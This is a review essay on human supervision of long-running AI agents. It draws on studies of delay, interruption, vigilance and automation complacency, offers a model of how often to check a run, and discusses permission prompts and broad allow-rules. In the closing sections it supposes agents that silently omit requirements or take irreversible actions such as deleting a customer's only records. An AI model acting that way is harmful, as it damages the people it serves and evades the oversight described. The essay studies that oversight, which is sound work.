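These studies lead to two opposed predictions about agents. When each instruction means a long wait, people may write it more carefully and settle difficult questions beforehand. But they may also turn to something else, stop following the work and check the result less before accepting it. The same person could do both, for example by writing a thorough specification in the evening and skimming the result in the morning.

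People tend to plan more when mistakes have worse consequences, as rover teams do and as people seemed to do when O'Donnell and Draper made them correct their mistakes. In his review *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* (1984), Ben Shneiderman argues that productivity depends on how often people make errors and how easily they recover, as well as on the computer's speed. If a programmer can undo an agent's changes with one command, it may be reasonable to give a vague instruction and then try again. However, people respond to the consequences they notice, and a silent defect causes the programmer no trouble that day but may cause a great deal later.

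Predictable delays make it easier to stay involved. Black's operators always waited 3.5 seconds and knew when to look for the result, whereas an agent may finish after 40 seconds or 40 minutes. In the RAND experiment, varying lockouts worked almost as well as fixed ones, which is some evidence that predictability matters less than this comparison suggests. But those participants stayed in the session with a single problem to solve, so they didn't have to decide when to come back.

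Waiting carefully helps little if the feedback is hard to interpret. Black's operators sometimes pressed the arm's jaws against the table without realising it, because they could not feel the contact. The arm was then stuck, and they could waste several rounds of moving and waiting before they found out why. They also lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, because the television picture gave a poor sense of depth. An agent's trace can similarly show its user plenty of information but no sign of the fault.

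Whether people have other work to do while they wait may matter most, because it affects both planning and attention. A lockout encourages planning because the person has to sit through it. Someone who can answer email or start another agent loses much less by waiting, so has less reason to get the instruction right the first time. The other work also draws their attention away from the run. The experiments that found better planning gave people one task and little else to do, whereas users of slow agents are usually told to work on something else.

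### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Most of these delays lasted seconds, so we can learn from them why people stop paying attention during the first minute of a run, but not whether they return better prepared after ten minutes than after eight hours. Miller guessed that the length of a wait matters little once a person has stopped paying attention. The RAND results are evidence against this, at least for people who have to sit through the wait, since eight minutes was worse than five.

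The machines also followed their instructions without reinterpreting them. Black's arm copied the operator's hand, so when it went to the wrong place, the operator's own movement was usually the cause. An AI agent has to interpret its instructions and fill in whatever the person left out. Careful planning reduces these gaps but can't remove them all.

In move-and-wait control, the operator could check the result of one small movement at a glance during each pause. An agent does far more between pauses, so each check takes longer, and fewer waits save less time than the formula predicts.

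The experimenters measured completion times, typing errors, numbers of moves and the quality of solutions. None of them planted a fault in the machine's work to see whether people would find it. Their results are good evidence that delay changes how people plan and pace their work, but we can't infer from them how many of an agent's mistakes a person will catch after a long wait.

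## Waits of a few minutes: where attention goes and what returning costs

Someone waiting for an agent has email, a phone and other work within reach, unlike participants in most older experiments on delay. Pu and colleagues studied what people do during micro-waits, first through interviews and then in an experiment with a tool meant to make that time more useful.

### Watching the agent or leaving it

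The 12 interviewees were engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, and 11 of them used agents several times a day. The interviewers asked them to go through their two or three most recent waits instead of describing what they usually did.

Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. They sometimes stopped a bad run this way, but most found the trace hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. One participant could not judge what the agent was doing at all and said, "I basically trust it." Another often failed to notice that a run had finished, even while watching for it.

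Eleven people switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. At least nine must have watched on some occasions and left on others. They found the choice hard because they couldn't tell how long a run would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Some people opened a second chat to plan their next step while they waited. The new chat had no record of the run, so they sometimes had to start another agent to gather the same background.

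### A side chat for the waiting time

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel next to the agent's own conversation. It uses the live run to list choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests directions to explore and answers questions about the work so far. Sidecar can't change the work, so users can try out half-formed ideas without triggering an edit.

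In the experiment, sixteen people from a large technology company worked with an agent, eight making short promotional videos and eight building small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and another with the ordinary interface, spending about 15 minutes on each. The researchers varied the order and asked participants to spend the waits as they naturally would, including on unrelated activities.

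| | Ordinary interface | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 | 7 |
| Attention drifted from the task (median rating, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |
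| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With the ordinary interface, people switched away during nearly half of the waits, although the typical wait was little more than a minute. They texted, shopped, answered a manager's questions and looked at lunch menus. With Sidecar, they switched away during one wait in nine. The waits were about equally long in both conditions, so latency can't explain the difference. What the screen shows during a wait also matters. With the ordinary interface, people switched away much more in the video task, where they saw little more than a spinner, than in the web task, where they could watch code and a trace build up.

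Time spent on other tabs is only a rough measure of attention. One participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone, and the 35% figure excludes time in programs outside the browser. The 119 waits also come from only 16 people, so a few people who often switch tabs could account for much of the gap.

It is less clear whether staying made people better at supervising the agent. They rated their understanding of the agent, and their awareness of choices they hadn't asked for, slightly higher with Sidecar, but the group was so small that the differences could easily be due to chance. Many said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code. Six participants said the panel helped them notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one of them stopped a run because of it. The researchers didn't plant any faults or count the errors people caught, so the experiment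 can't show whether Sidecar makes oversight more effective.

Participants also found the task more mentally demanding with Sidecar. They had to interpret its suggestions and work out how they related to the run, and one described a loop of thinking ahead while new suggestions kept arriving. Some of this effort probably came from learning an unfamiliar tool, but some was thinking about the task itself, which supervision requires. Five participants said they were interested partly because Sidecar was new, and a single session at one company can't show whether people would still use it after a month.

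### From leaving the run to remembering it

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the billing function, expects it to take three minutes and opens their email. The first risk is that the estimate is wrong. In *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023), Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green of Google studied a similar decision by programmers waiting for a build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program. According to a summary in the newsletter DX, they surveyed developers as they started builds over two weeks. Developers decided what to do based on how long they expected the build to take, and they often guessed wrong. They might go to lunch if they expected an hour, or review a small piece of code if they expected a few minutes.

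Jaspan and Green had also hoped to find a waiting time below which developers stay on task, but found none. Every reduction made developers more likely to stay, though longer builds needed proportionally larger reductions. This counts against Miller's prediction that growing delays would cause sudden drops in efficiency, at least for waits of this kind.

A user who opens their email may stay away from the task for much longer than three minutes. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. When an email alert drew them away, they took an average of 9 minutes and 33 seconds to return to any of the programs they had left. After an instant message, they took 8 minutes. They often went on to other programs after dealing with the message, and in interviews they seemed largely unaware of how much time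 this took.

If a user took an email break of that length during a 76-second run, the finished work would sit untouched for more than eight minutes. The comparison is rough, because the employees were responding to messages, not filling time. But it illustrates how the delay before anyone looks at an agent's work can depend more on what else the user is doing than on the agent's speed.

The user also has to remember that the agent is running. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took significantly longer to return to a window when other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than when it was mostly visible. Some agent users keep the run in sight for this reason. One participant in the Sidecar experiment used a phone for other things so that the agent could stay on the screen. In Matsen Group's *The human experience of coding with an agent*, a scientist describes keeping well-defined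 runs on a separate monitor while doing mundane tasks, but staying present when planning a major change.

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, measured how long office workers stay away from interrupted work in general. They followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers for more than 700 hours and timed their activities to the second. People resumed 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, and worked on an average of 2.26 other things before returning. The times varied widely, so a minority of long absences probably raised the average.

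In an interview with Gallup, Gloria Mark gave a similar figure, 23 minutes and 15 seconds, for how long people took to return to interrupted work. People often misquote it as the time needed to regain concentration, but those interrupted still had to find their place after they returned.

Users who check email while an agent runs are usually interrupting themselves. In the study by Mark and colleagues, people took an average of 29 minutes to resume work after interrupting themselves and 22 minutes and 37 seconds after an outside interruption, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Mark and colleagues suggest that people may have been more involved in their work when someone else interrupted them, and so more eager to return to it.

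Programmers may underestimate how disruptive it is to interrupt themselves. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) summarises a study which found that self-interruptions were more disruptive than outside ones, though programmers believed the opposite. These results may overstate the harm of leaving a running agent, because the person isn't abandoning work they could otherwise continue.

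### Rebuilding the context

When the user returns, they need to recall what they were doing and what they meant to check. Psychologists measure part of this effort as the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task.

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) explains the lag in terms of ordinary memory. A goal is a mental representation of an intention, such as checking whether the function subtracts refunds. The more active a goal is, the more readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. When the user turns to email, the goal of answering a message has to become more active than the goal of checking refunds, which begins to fade. To come to mind again, the faded goal has to compete with everything the user has thought about since.

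According to this account, people need a cue to recover a suspended goal. The cue must be present when they leave, so that they can link it to the goal, and again when they return. An open file with the cursor on the refund calculation could be such a cue.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested whether longer interruptions lead to longer lags. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer switched them to a second task, in which they followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In one experiment, these interruptions lasted between 3 and 58 seconds. The average lag closely followed a logarithmic curve:

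L = 1.03 + 0.19 × ln(t)

L is the resumption lag and t is the length of the interruption, both in seconds. The formula gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.80 seconds after 58 seconds. Each doubling of the interruption adds about 0.13 seconds, so the lag grows fastest during the first few seconds. The researchers estimated that the curve begins to level off after about 15 to 25 seconds. Students took a wrong next step after 2% of the 3-second interruptions, compared with 10% of those lasting 38 or 58 seconds.

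Longer interruptions did more harm when the interrupting task was demanding, probably because people had less chance to rehearse what they had been doing. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006), another puzzle experiment, also found slower recovery after longer and more complex interruptions. A user who answers a difficult email should therefore have more trouble returning to the agent than one who stares out of the window for the same time.

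These lags are tiny because the students only had to remember which button to press next, but programmers have much more to recover. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes. In the sessions that contained any editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10% of the time and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. They usually looked through several other parts of the code first.

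Some of that time had nothing to do with forgetting. The programmers may have been debugging or starting something new, and the recordings don't show whether they were doing this or trying to remember. Iqbal and Horvitz had a similar difficulty. After reopening one of the programs they had left, people took another 11 to 16 minutes on average to resume their earlier activity, but they spent part of this time moving between other windows.

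These people were also returning to work that had stayed as they left it. An agent keeps changing the files while the user is away, so the line of code that would have served as a reminder may have moved or disappeared. In separate puzzle experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people recovered their goals more slowly when the experimenters changed the visual cues during the interruption. Agent users are probably slowed in the same way, and they must also learn what the agent has done.

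But agent users can skip the effort of recovering the context. A programmer has to understand a half-written function again before continuing it, whereas someone supervising an agent can accept the finished function without remembering the question about refunds. A quick return to an agent may therefore mean that the user recovered the context easily or that they never tried.

### Two things to monitor at once

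Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent running differs from an ordinary interruption. Interruptions are usually described as a shift of attention from one task to another, where the main difficulty is returning to the first task. A running agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so the user has to keep track of it while working on the other task.

Six of the 16 participants in the Sidecar experiment described being interrupted a second time when they had to break off their side activity to check whether the agent needed them. One said "your vigilance is everywhere". With Sidecar, participants said they noticed when the agent finished because they were already looking at the same page.

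This argument is plausible, but it rests on what participants said, because the researchers did not measure how well people did the side activity or how often they thought about the agent. Divided attention may even have an advantage, since Monk and colleagues point out that quick glances at a suspended task can keep it fresh in memory. They suggest that people who alternate between tasks should switch at least every 15 seconds if they want to resume quickly. Someone who keeps glancing at the agent may therefore do the other work badly but return to the agent well prepared. A user who becomes absorbed in the other work avoids the strain of monitoring both but finds it harder to return.

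### Announced waits and notifications

Deep research tools, which gather sources and write a report, tell users to leave during the wait, then notify them when the report is ready. Users don't have to keep checking whether it's done, but the notification doesn't help them catch an error halfway through.

Evidence from email suggests that people differ in how much they benefit from such alerts. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) logged 20 people's computer use for a week with email notifications on and a week with them off. Without notifications, 12 people opened their email program about 41% less often and apparently concentrated better. The other eight opened it about 131% more often, seemingly to make up for the missing notifications. These changes largely cancelled out across the whole group.

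All 20 participants had the notifications on first, so something else may have changed between the weeks. An agent also finishes each run only once, while email keeps arriving, so a completion notification should distract less than a stream of email alerts unless the user has many agents running.

A notification lets people know when to come back, but they also need an estimate of the wait to decide what to do when they leave. Jaspan and Green recommend making build times more consistent or telling developers how long to expect, so that they can choose a suitable activity. Participants in the Sidecar study repeatedly asked for such estimates.

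Pu and colleagues tried using an AI model to predict the length of each wait from the user's instruction and other early signs. The predictions weren't accurate enough to use. They tended to be too long and depended heavily on the model and product. The researchers suspect that agents are harder to predict than builds because agents try different approaches and go back when one fails.

Knowing how long a wait will last may not make returning any easier. Monk and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hodgetts and Jones told people in advance how long an interruption would last, and this made no difference to how fast they resumed. Those interruptions lasted only 6 or 18 seconds, so people had no chance to plan around them. An accurate estimate is more likely to help people decide whether to leave and what to do meanwhile.

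### Whether minutes are worse than hours

Short waits are awkward, so a run of several hours may seem easier to supervise. The user can finish a thought, write down what to check and give another task their full attention. There is good evidence that preparing to leave a task in this way helps. In a study by Trafton and colleagues (2003), participants who had an eight-second warning before an interruption used it to prepare and resumed the task faster than those who had no warning, although the group without a warning improved with practice.

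People also prepare without being told to. Participants in Iqbal and Horvitz's 2007 study finished paragraphs at a much higher rate between an alert and switching away. DeLine and Parnin (*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. A user is unlikely to write a note about refunds if they expect an agent to take one minute, but may well write one before leaving it to run overnight.

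Preparing to leave a task can also make it easier to stay away. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people were least likely to resume their original work within two hours when they had delayed before answering an email alert, even though the delay seemed to give them time to leave the work in good order. The researchers suggest that these people became more deeply involved in other things. They may also have nearly finished the task and so had less reason to hurry back.

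Longer absences leave more time to forget, but the laboratory results don't show how much this matters. If Monk and colleagues' curve continued to eight hours, someone returning then would need only about 0.9 seconds longer to resume than someone returning after five minutes. However, the researchers draw no conclusions beyond one minute, and remembering the next button is very different from remembering the design of a billing system. An earlier study they cite found no loss of performance after interruptions of either 30 seconds or 2.75 minutes, but its measures may have been too coarse to detect one. Parnin and Rugaber's recordings cover much longer breaks, but their paper does not report whether programmers took longer to resume after a night away than after a coffee break.

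The time a user spends recovering context depends on how often they return as well as how long each recovery takes. Suppose an agent does an hour of work in ten turns of six minutes, and the user needs two minutes to recover the context after each turn, or 20 minutes in total. If the agent instead works for the hour without stopping, the user saves time as long as the single recovery takes less than 20 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how one hour-long wait could require less recovery time than ten short ones, even if people forget more during it. The saving would shrink if the agent had changed so much of the work that the user had to study it from the beginning.

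None of these studies compared waits of minutes and hours on the same agent run, so the claim that minutes are worse is an inference from experiments on other tasks. The claim also concerns lost time and divided attention, which may not predict how many faults people find. A user who returns every six minutes is interrupted ten times an hour, but each return is also a chance to notice that the agent has left out the refunds.

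## Runs of hours: why continuous watching fails and how often to look

The simplest way to avoid losing track of a long run is to stay and watch it. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. Radar operators on British aircraft were missing more signs of German submarines the longer they watched their screens, even though they had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

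### Mackworth's clock test

Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

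*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter concerned mainly with tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly over the rest. People who took a break recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, compares results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

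In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. If the same holds for supervising agents, someone who watches an eight-hour run will spend nearly all of it at the lower level.

Telling people to pay attention does not reliably help. Mackworth had one group wait for a telephone message while they watched the clock. After an hour, the message came and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Another group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and was warned to expect more signals then. This made no difference, so the phone call may have helped mainly because it broke the monotony.

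In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that attention declines regardless of expertise or motivation, and that designers should plan for this instead of relying on willpower. Some evidence suggests that training can help. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline. But they were looking for the same thing every time, and an agent can go wrong in a new way on each run.

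An agent's trace is also more varied than a clock, which might make it easier to watch. Studies of complex displays have had mixed results. One experimenter found that when people monitored three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. Others had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Interesting material may therefore keep detection from declining even while people continue to miss signals.

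### Why people report fewer signals

People may report fewer signals because they can no longer tell signals from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, the first is a loss of sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. Researchers distinguish the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of signals that were not there.

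Suppose a user watches an agent's trace and flags any step that looks wrong. These figures are invented:

| | Real errors flagged | Harmless steps flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 |

The user misses the same number of errors in both later cases, but with a stricter criterion they also flag fewer harmless steps. d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real errors flagged, F is the share of harmless steps flagged, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. At the start of the watch, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

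Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity explains the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion changed, but Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in most of them, including many where his rule predicted none.

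Thomson and colleagues challenged such findings in 2016. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise hardly any false alarms. If people become stricter about what they report, false alarms cannot fall much further, so only correct reports decline, which looks like lost sensitivity. To test this, the researchers had people look for the names of four-legged animals and, in one group, added names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to only these two kinds of animal name, people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Critics objected to the study's theory and methods, and *The vigilance decrement* points out that the study ignores much of the earlier literature.

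People may also stop attending altogether, for example by looking away or daydreaming. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that found evidence of all three causes. In later studies with the same method, only lapses of attention and a stricter criterion were robust predictors.

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to experience. In 1978, Craig examined 30 published studies and found that people tend to expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A user who begins by stopping the agent at every odd step may similarly be learning which steps are harmless.

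Each cause has a different remedy. Breaks should help with lapses. In one early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. If users have become reluctant to raise a doubt, letting them question the agent without stopping the run would help. If they are losing sensitivity, the screen could show the requirements next to the agent's actions, so that users don't have to remember them.

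Someone checking a fast-moving trace for a missing refund has to compare each step with a remembered requirement, as in the tasks where Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell. But in the analysis of 138 conditions, a faster pace worsened the loss of sensitivity only for sensory signals such as tones, not for symbols such as digits. A trace is mostly text, so it isn't clear that reading one causes the same loss.

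### Rare errors are easier to miss

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2% to 36%, and both correct reports and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2005 for visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. Each image is a separate search, so this problem may also affect someone who reviews an agent's work only after it has finished.

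*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had trained with rare ones, even when both groups faced the same signal rate. A user whose first months are with a very reliable agent may therefore be worse at spotting errors later than someone who started with an unreliable one.

A more reliable agent can still be safer, even if its user becomes less alert. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 runs contain an error and the user catches 80% of them, which leaves four undetected. A better agent makes errors in only four of 100 runs, and its less alert user catches half, which leaves two. The result would be worse only if the share of errors the user misses rose by a larger factor than the number of errors fell, or if the remaining errors were much more harmful.

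### Complacency when people have other tasks

The radar operators had one job, but someone who supervises an agent for hours usually has others. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to maintain the right level. A computer did the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that drifted from their normal position. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

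Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or nine. For others, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

The two groups performed about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people whose computer had constant reliability caught significantly fewer of its misses. Those with variable reliability were catching more than 80% after the fourth block. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

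*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes of using the automation alongside other tasks, how well people caught the computer's misses depended on whether its reliability was constant or variable. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught the misses very efficiently in both cases. They could evidently see the failures, so the other tasks must have drawn their attention away. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

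We can't infer that someone with no other work could watch an agent all day, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were frequent. The computer missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes.

Surprisingly, people whose computer always caught nine faults were no better at catching its misses than people whose computer always caught 14, even though the first group had far more reason to check. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when a machine's behaviour never varies, people form a fixed view of it early on and then stop questioning that view. However, each group was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

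An agent's reliability varies from task to task, which should keep its users more alert, but only if they notice the failures. An agent that mostly fails silently, as with the missing refunds, will seem consistently reliable.

### Losing track of the work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people to take over when the machine fails. But people who rarely do the work get out of practice, and they know less about what is happening when they have to step in. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour.

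Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people who had been less involved took longer to decide what to do. They also had poorer situation awareness (noticing the relevant facts and understanding their significance). Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had been receiving information passively instead of working with it. In the billing example, a user might see in the trace that the agent has edited the balance calculation but not realise that members will now be billed for money they don't owe.

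Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply these ideas to AI agents. They argue that people need to supervise agents during the run, because reviewing the output alone does not catch every error and no one can test every sequence of actions in advance. But they argue that users cannot keep up with all the reasoning, plans and tool calls an agent produces, and that long reliance on AI weakens the judgement that supervision requires. They propose redesigning the agents and the workplace, including adding screens that help people regain their understanding and rotating supervisors.

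Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from older automation or from developers' accounts of their own experience. They discuss both skill loss, which may take months or years, and losing track of a run, which can happen within minutes. Longer runs could make users lose track even if they still write code every day.

The comparison with a pilot or plant operator is also imperfect, because they may have to take over within seconds, whereas someone who finds an agent in a confusing state can usually stop it and take half an hour to understand what happened. Poor situation awareness mostly makes each of that person's checks slower, or tempts them to skip the difficult part.

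### When looking rarely is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to describing the people in Parasuraman's experiments as complacent, because calling them complacent blames them for missing a signal. They argued, as quoted in Aerossurance's article on safety investigations, *Complacency*, that even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss things, because they can't look everywhere at once. To call someone complacent, we need to know how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

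Each fault the computer missed was visible on the gauges for ten seconds, so a participant had to look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, to be certain of catching every one. With the more reliable computer, those 60 looks would have revealed two faults. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would have caught about half the faults and had more time for the joystick and the fuel, where the experimenters had told them to concentrate.

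The engineer John Senders had already proposed a standard for how often to look at a dial. He based it on a theorem from communications engineering, which states that following a signal that varies at up to W cycles per second requires 2W samples per second. A needle that takes at least ten seconds to swing back and forth therefore needs a look every five seconds. In Senders's experiments, people looked more often at the faster dials. Later eye-tracking research found that a dial's position also affected how often people looked at it, which suggests that they also consider the effort of looking.

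Senders's rule assumes that the observer wants to know the dial's position at every moment, whatever the effort. In 1970, Sheridan, who had worked on the delayed remote arms, took that effort into account. A supervisor's information gets steadily older and less useful after each look, so the supervisor should look again when the expected benefit justifies the time and effort.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a cost model to earlier data from a flight simulation with one automated task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimum. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The model's optimal division of attention was the same at every level of reliability, though this result depends on the costs the modellers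 assigned, and other costs can give a different result.

### A simple model of how often to look

The following model is an illustration, not a finding about real users. Suppose someone checks an agent every T minutes. Each look costs them c minutes, including the resumption lag. The agent makes errors at an average rate of λ per minute, and each error costs k minutes of repair work for every minute that nobody notices it. If every look reveals any error present, an error will go unnoticed for half an interval on average. The total cost per minute of the run is:

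c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as the looks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(λk))

With one error every 120 minutes, a cost of one minute per look, and k = 1, the best interval is √240, or about 15.5 minutes. Other values give these results:

| Cost of a look | Average time between errors | Best interval | Total cost per hour |
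|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 hours | 15.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 hours | 35 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| 1 minute | 8 hours | 31 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 8 hours | 69 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The user should look half as often if errors become four times rarer, and slightly less than half as often if each look takes five times as much effort. A user who looks less often at a more reliable agent, or at one whose work takes a long time to understand, may therefore be making a good decision. If the run is shorter than the best interval between looks, it makes sense to wait until the end.

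The exact interval matters little in this model. Someone who believes that errors are four times rarer than they are will check every 31 minutes instead of every 15.5, which raises the total cost by only 25%. That person is complacent by this standard, but not disastrously so. Checking too often can be just as wasteful, since checking every eight minutes raises the total cost by about as much as checking every 31.

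Each look will probably take longer as the interval grows, because there is more to read after an hour than after ten minutes. If reading time is proportional to the amount of new work, the best interval stays the same, since the user has to read it all eventually. Longer intervals are worthwhile because each return takes a fixed amount of time on top of the reading. But if people lose track of the work as Endsley and Kiris describe, an hour of it may take more than six times as long to understand as ten minutes of it. The user should then look more often than the formula recommends.

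A more serious weakness is the assumption that every look reveals every error. Suppose instead that each look has a probability p of revealing a given error. The average time an error goes unnoticed is then T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

T* = √(c/(λk(1/p − 1/2)))

With the original figures and p = 0.5, this gives about nine minutes instead of 15.5. People who often miss errors should therefore look more often, if each look gives them a fresh chance to catch the error. But someone who doesn't think of refunds at the first look may not think of them at the tenth either, and if p is zero, looking more often won't help.

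Research on agent users hasn't yet produced good estimates of p. Pu and colleagues planted no faults, Dissanayake and colleagues planted them only in small tasks, and Anthropic's records can't show which errors users missed. None of these studies measured how detection changes over several hours of watching an agent, so the claim that detection declines as it did in Mackworth's test is still inferred from other kinds of work.

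Another assumption in the model is that an error does the same damage every minute. In the overnight billing job, the damage would accelerate as the mistake about refunds spread, so long gaps between checks would allow much more damage than the formula predicts. It may then be better to check several times early in the run, while the agent is making the choices that everything else depends on, and less often later.

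The formula doesn't work for irreversible harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records or emails thousands of wrong bills, the damage is complete at once, and finding out two minutes later is little better than finding out after two hours. Because the loss no longer depends on how long the error goes unnoticed, k would be zero and the best interval would be infinite, so the user would never look, however large the loss. To prevent such harm, someone has to block the action in advance or decide whether to allow it before the agent goes ahead.

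## Permission prompts and why people approve them unread

Permission prompts can prevent irreversible harm, but only if the user is there to answer and takes the trouble to read the request.

### When the agent waits for the user

Suppose the agent in the overnight billing job works for ten minutes and then asks to run a command on a database. The user is asleep, so the agent sits idle until morning and completes only ten minutes of work in eight hours. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of five harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and pass its requests to the user. Four of them wait indefinitely for an answer. Waiting is safer than approving requests automatically, but it becomes the slowest part of the run when the user is away.

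Operators of delayed remote arms had to wait for the machine after every move. With permission prompts the agent waits for the user, but each wait still adds to the total time. An hour of agent work with ten prompts takes about 62 minutes if the user answers each one in ten seconds. If the user is reading email and takes nine and a half minutes to come back each time, the average after an email alert for the office workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study, the same work takes two hours and 35 minutes.

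A user who wants to avoid losing time to permission prompts can stay and watch, but then gains little from handing the task over. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with its original default settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The user can also answer faster, which usually means reading less, or grant a standing permission that removes all later prompts of the same kind. Users therefore gain more from granting broad permissions on longer runs, although each action is as risky as before.

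### Standing permissions

Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which approves a whole class of commands in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created such a rule for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad as one allowing any shell command, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

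About 62% of users have at some point gone further, by bypassing the prompts or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Some of these users may have good reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they were more willing to grant permissions when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, where it can do less damage.

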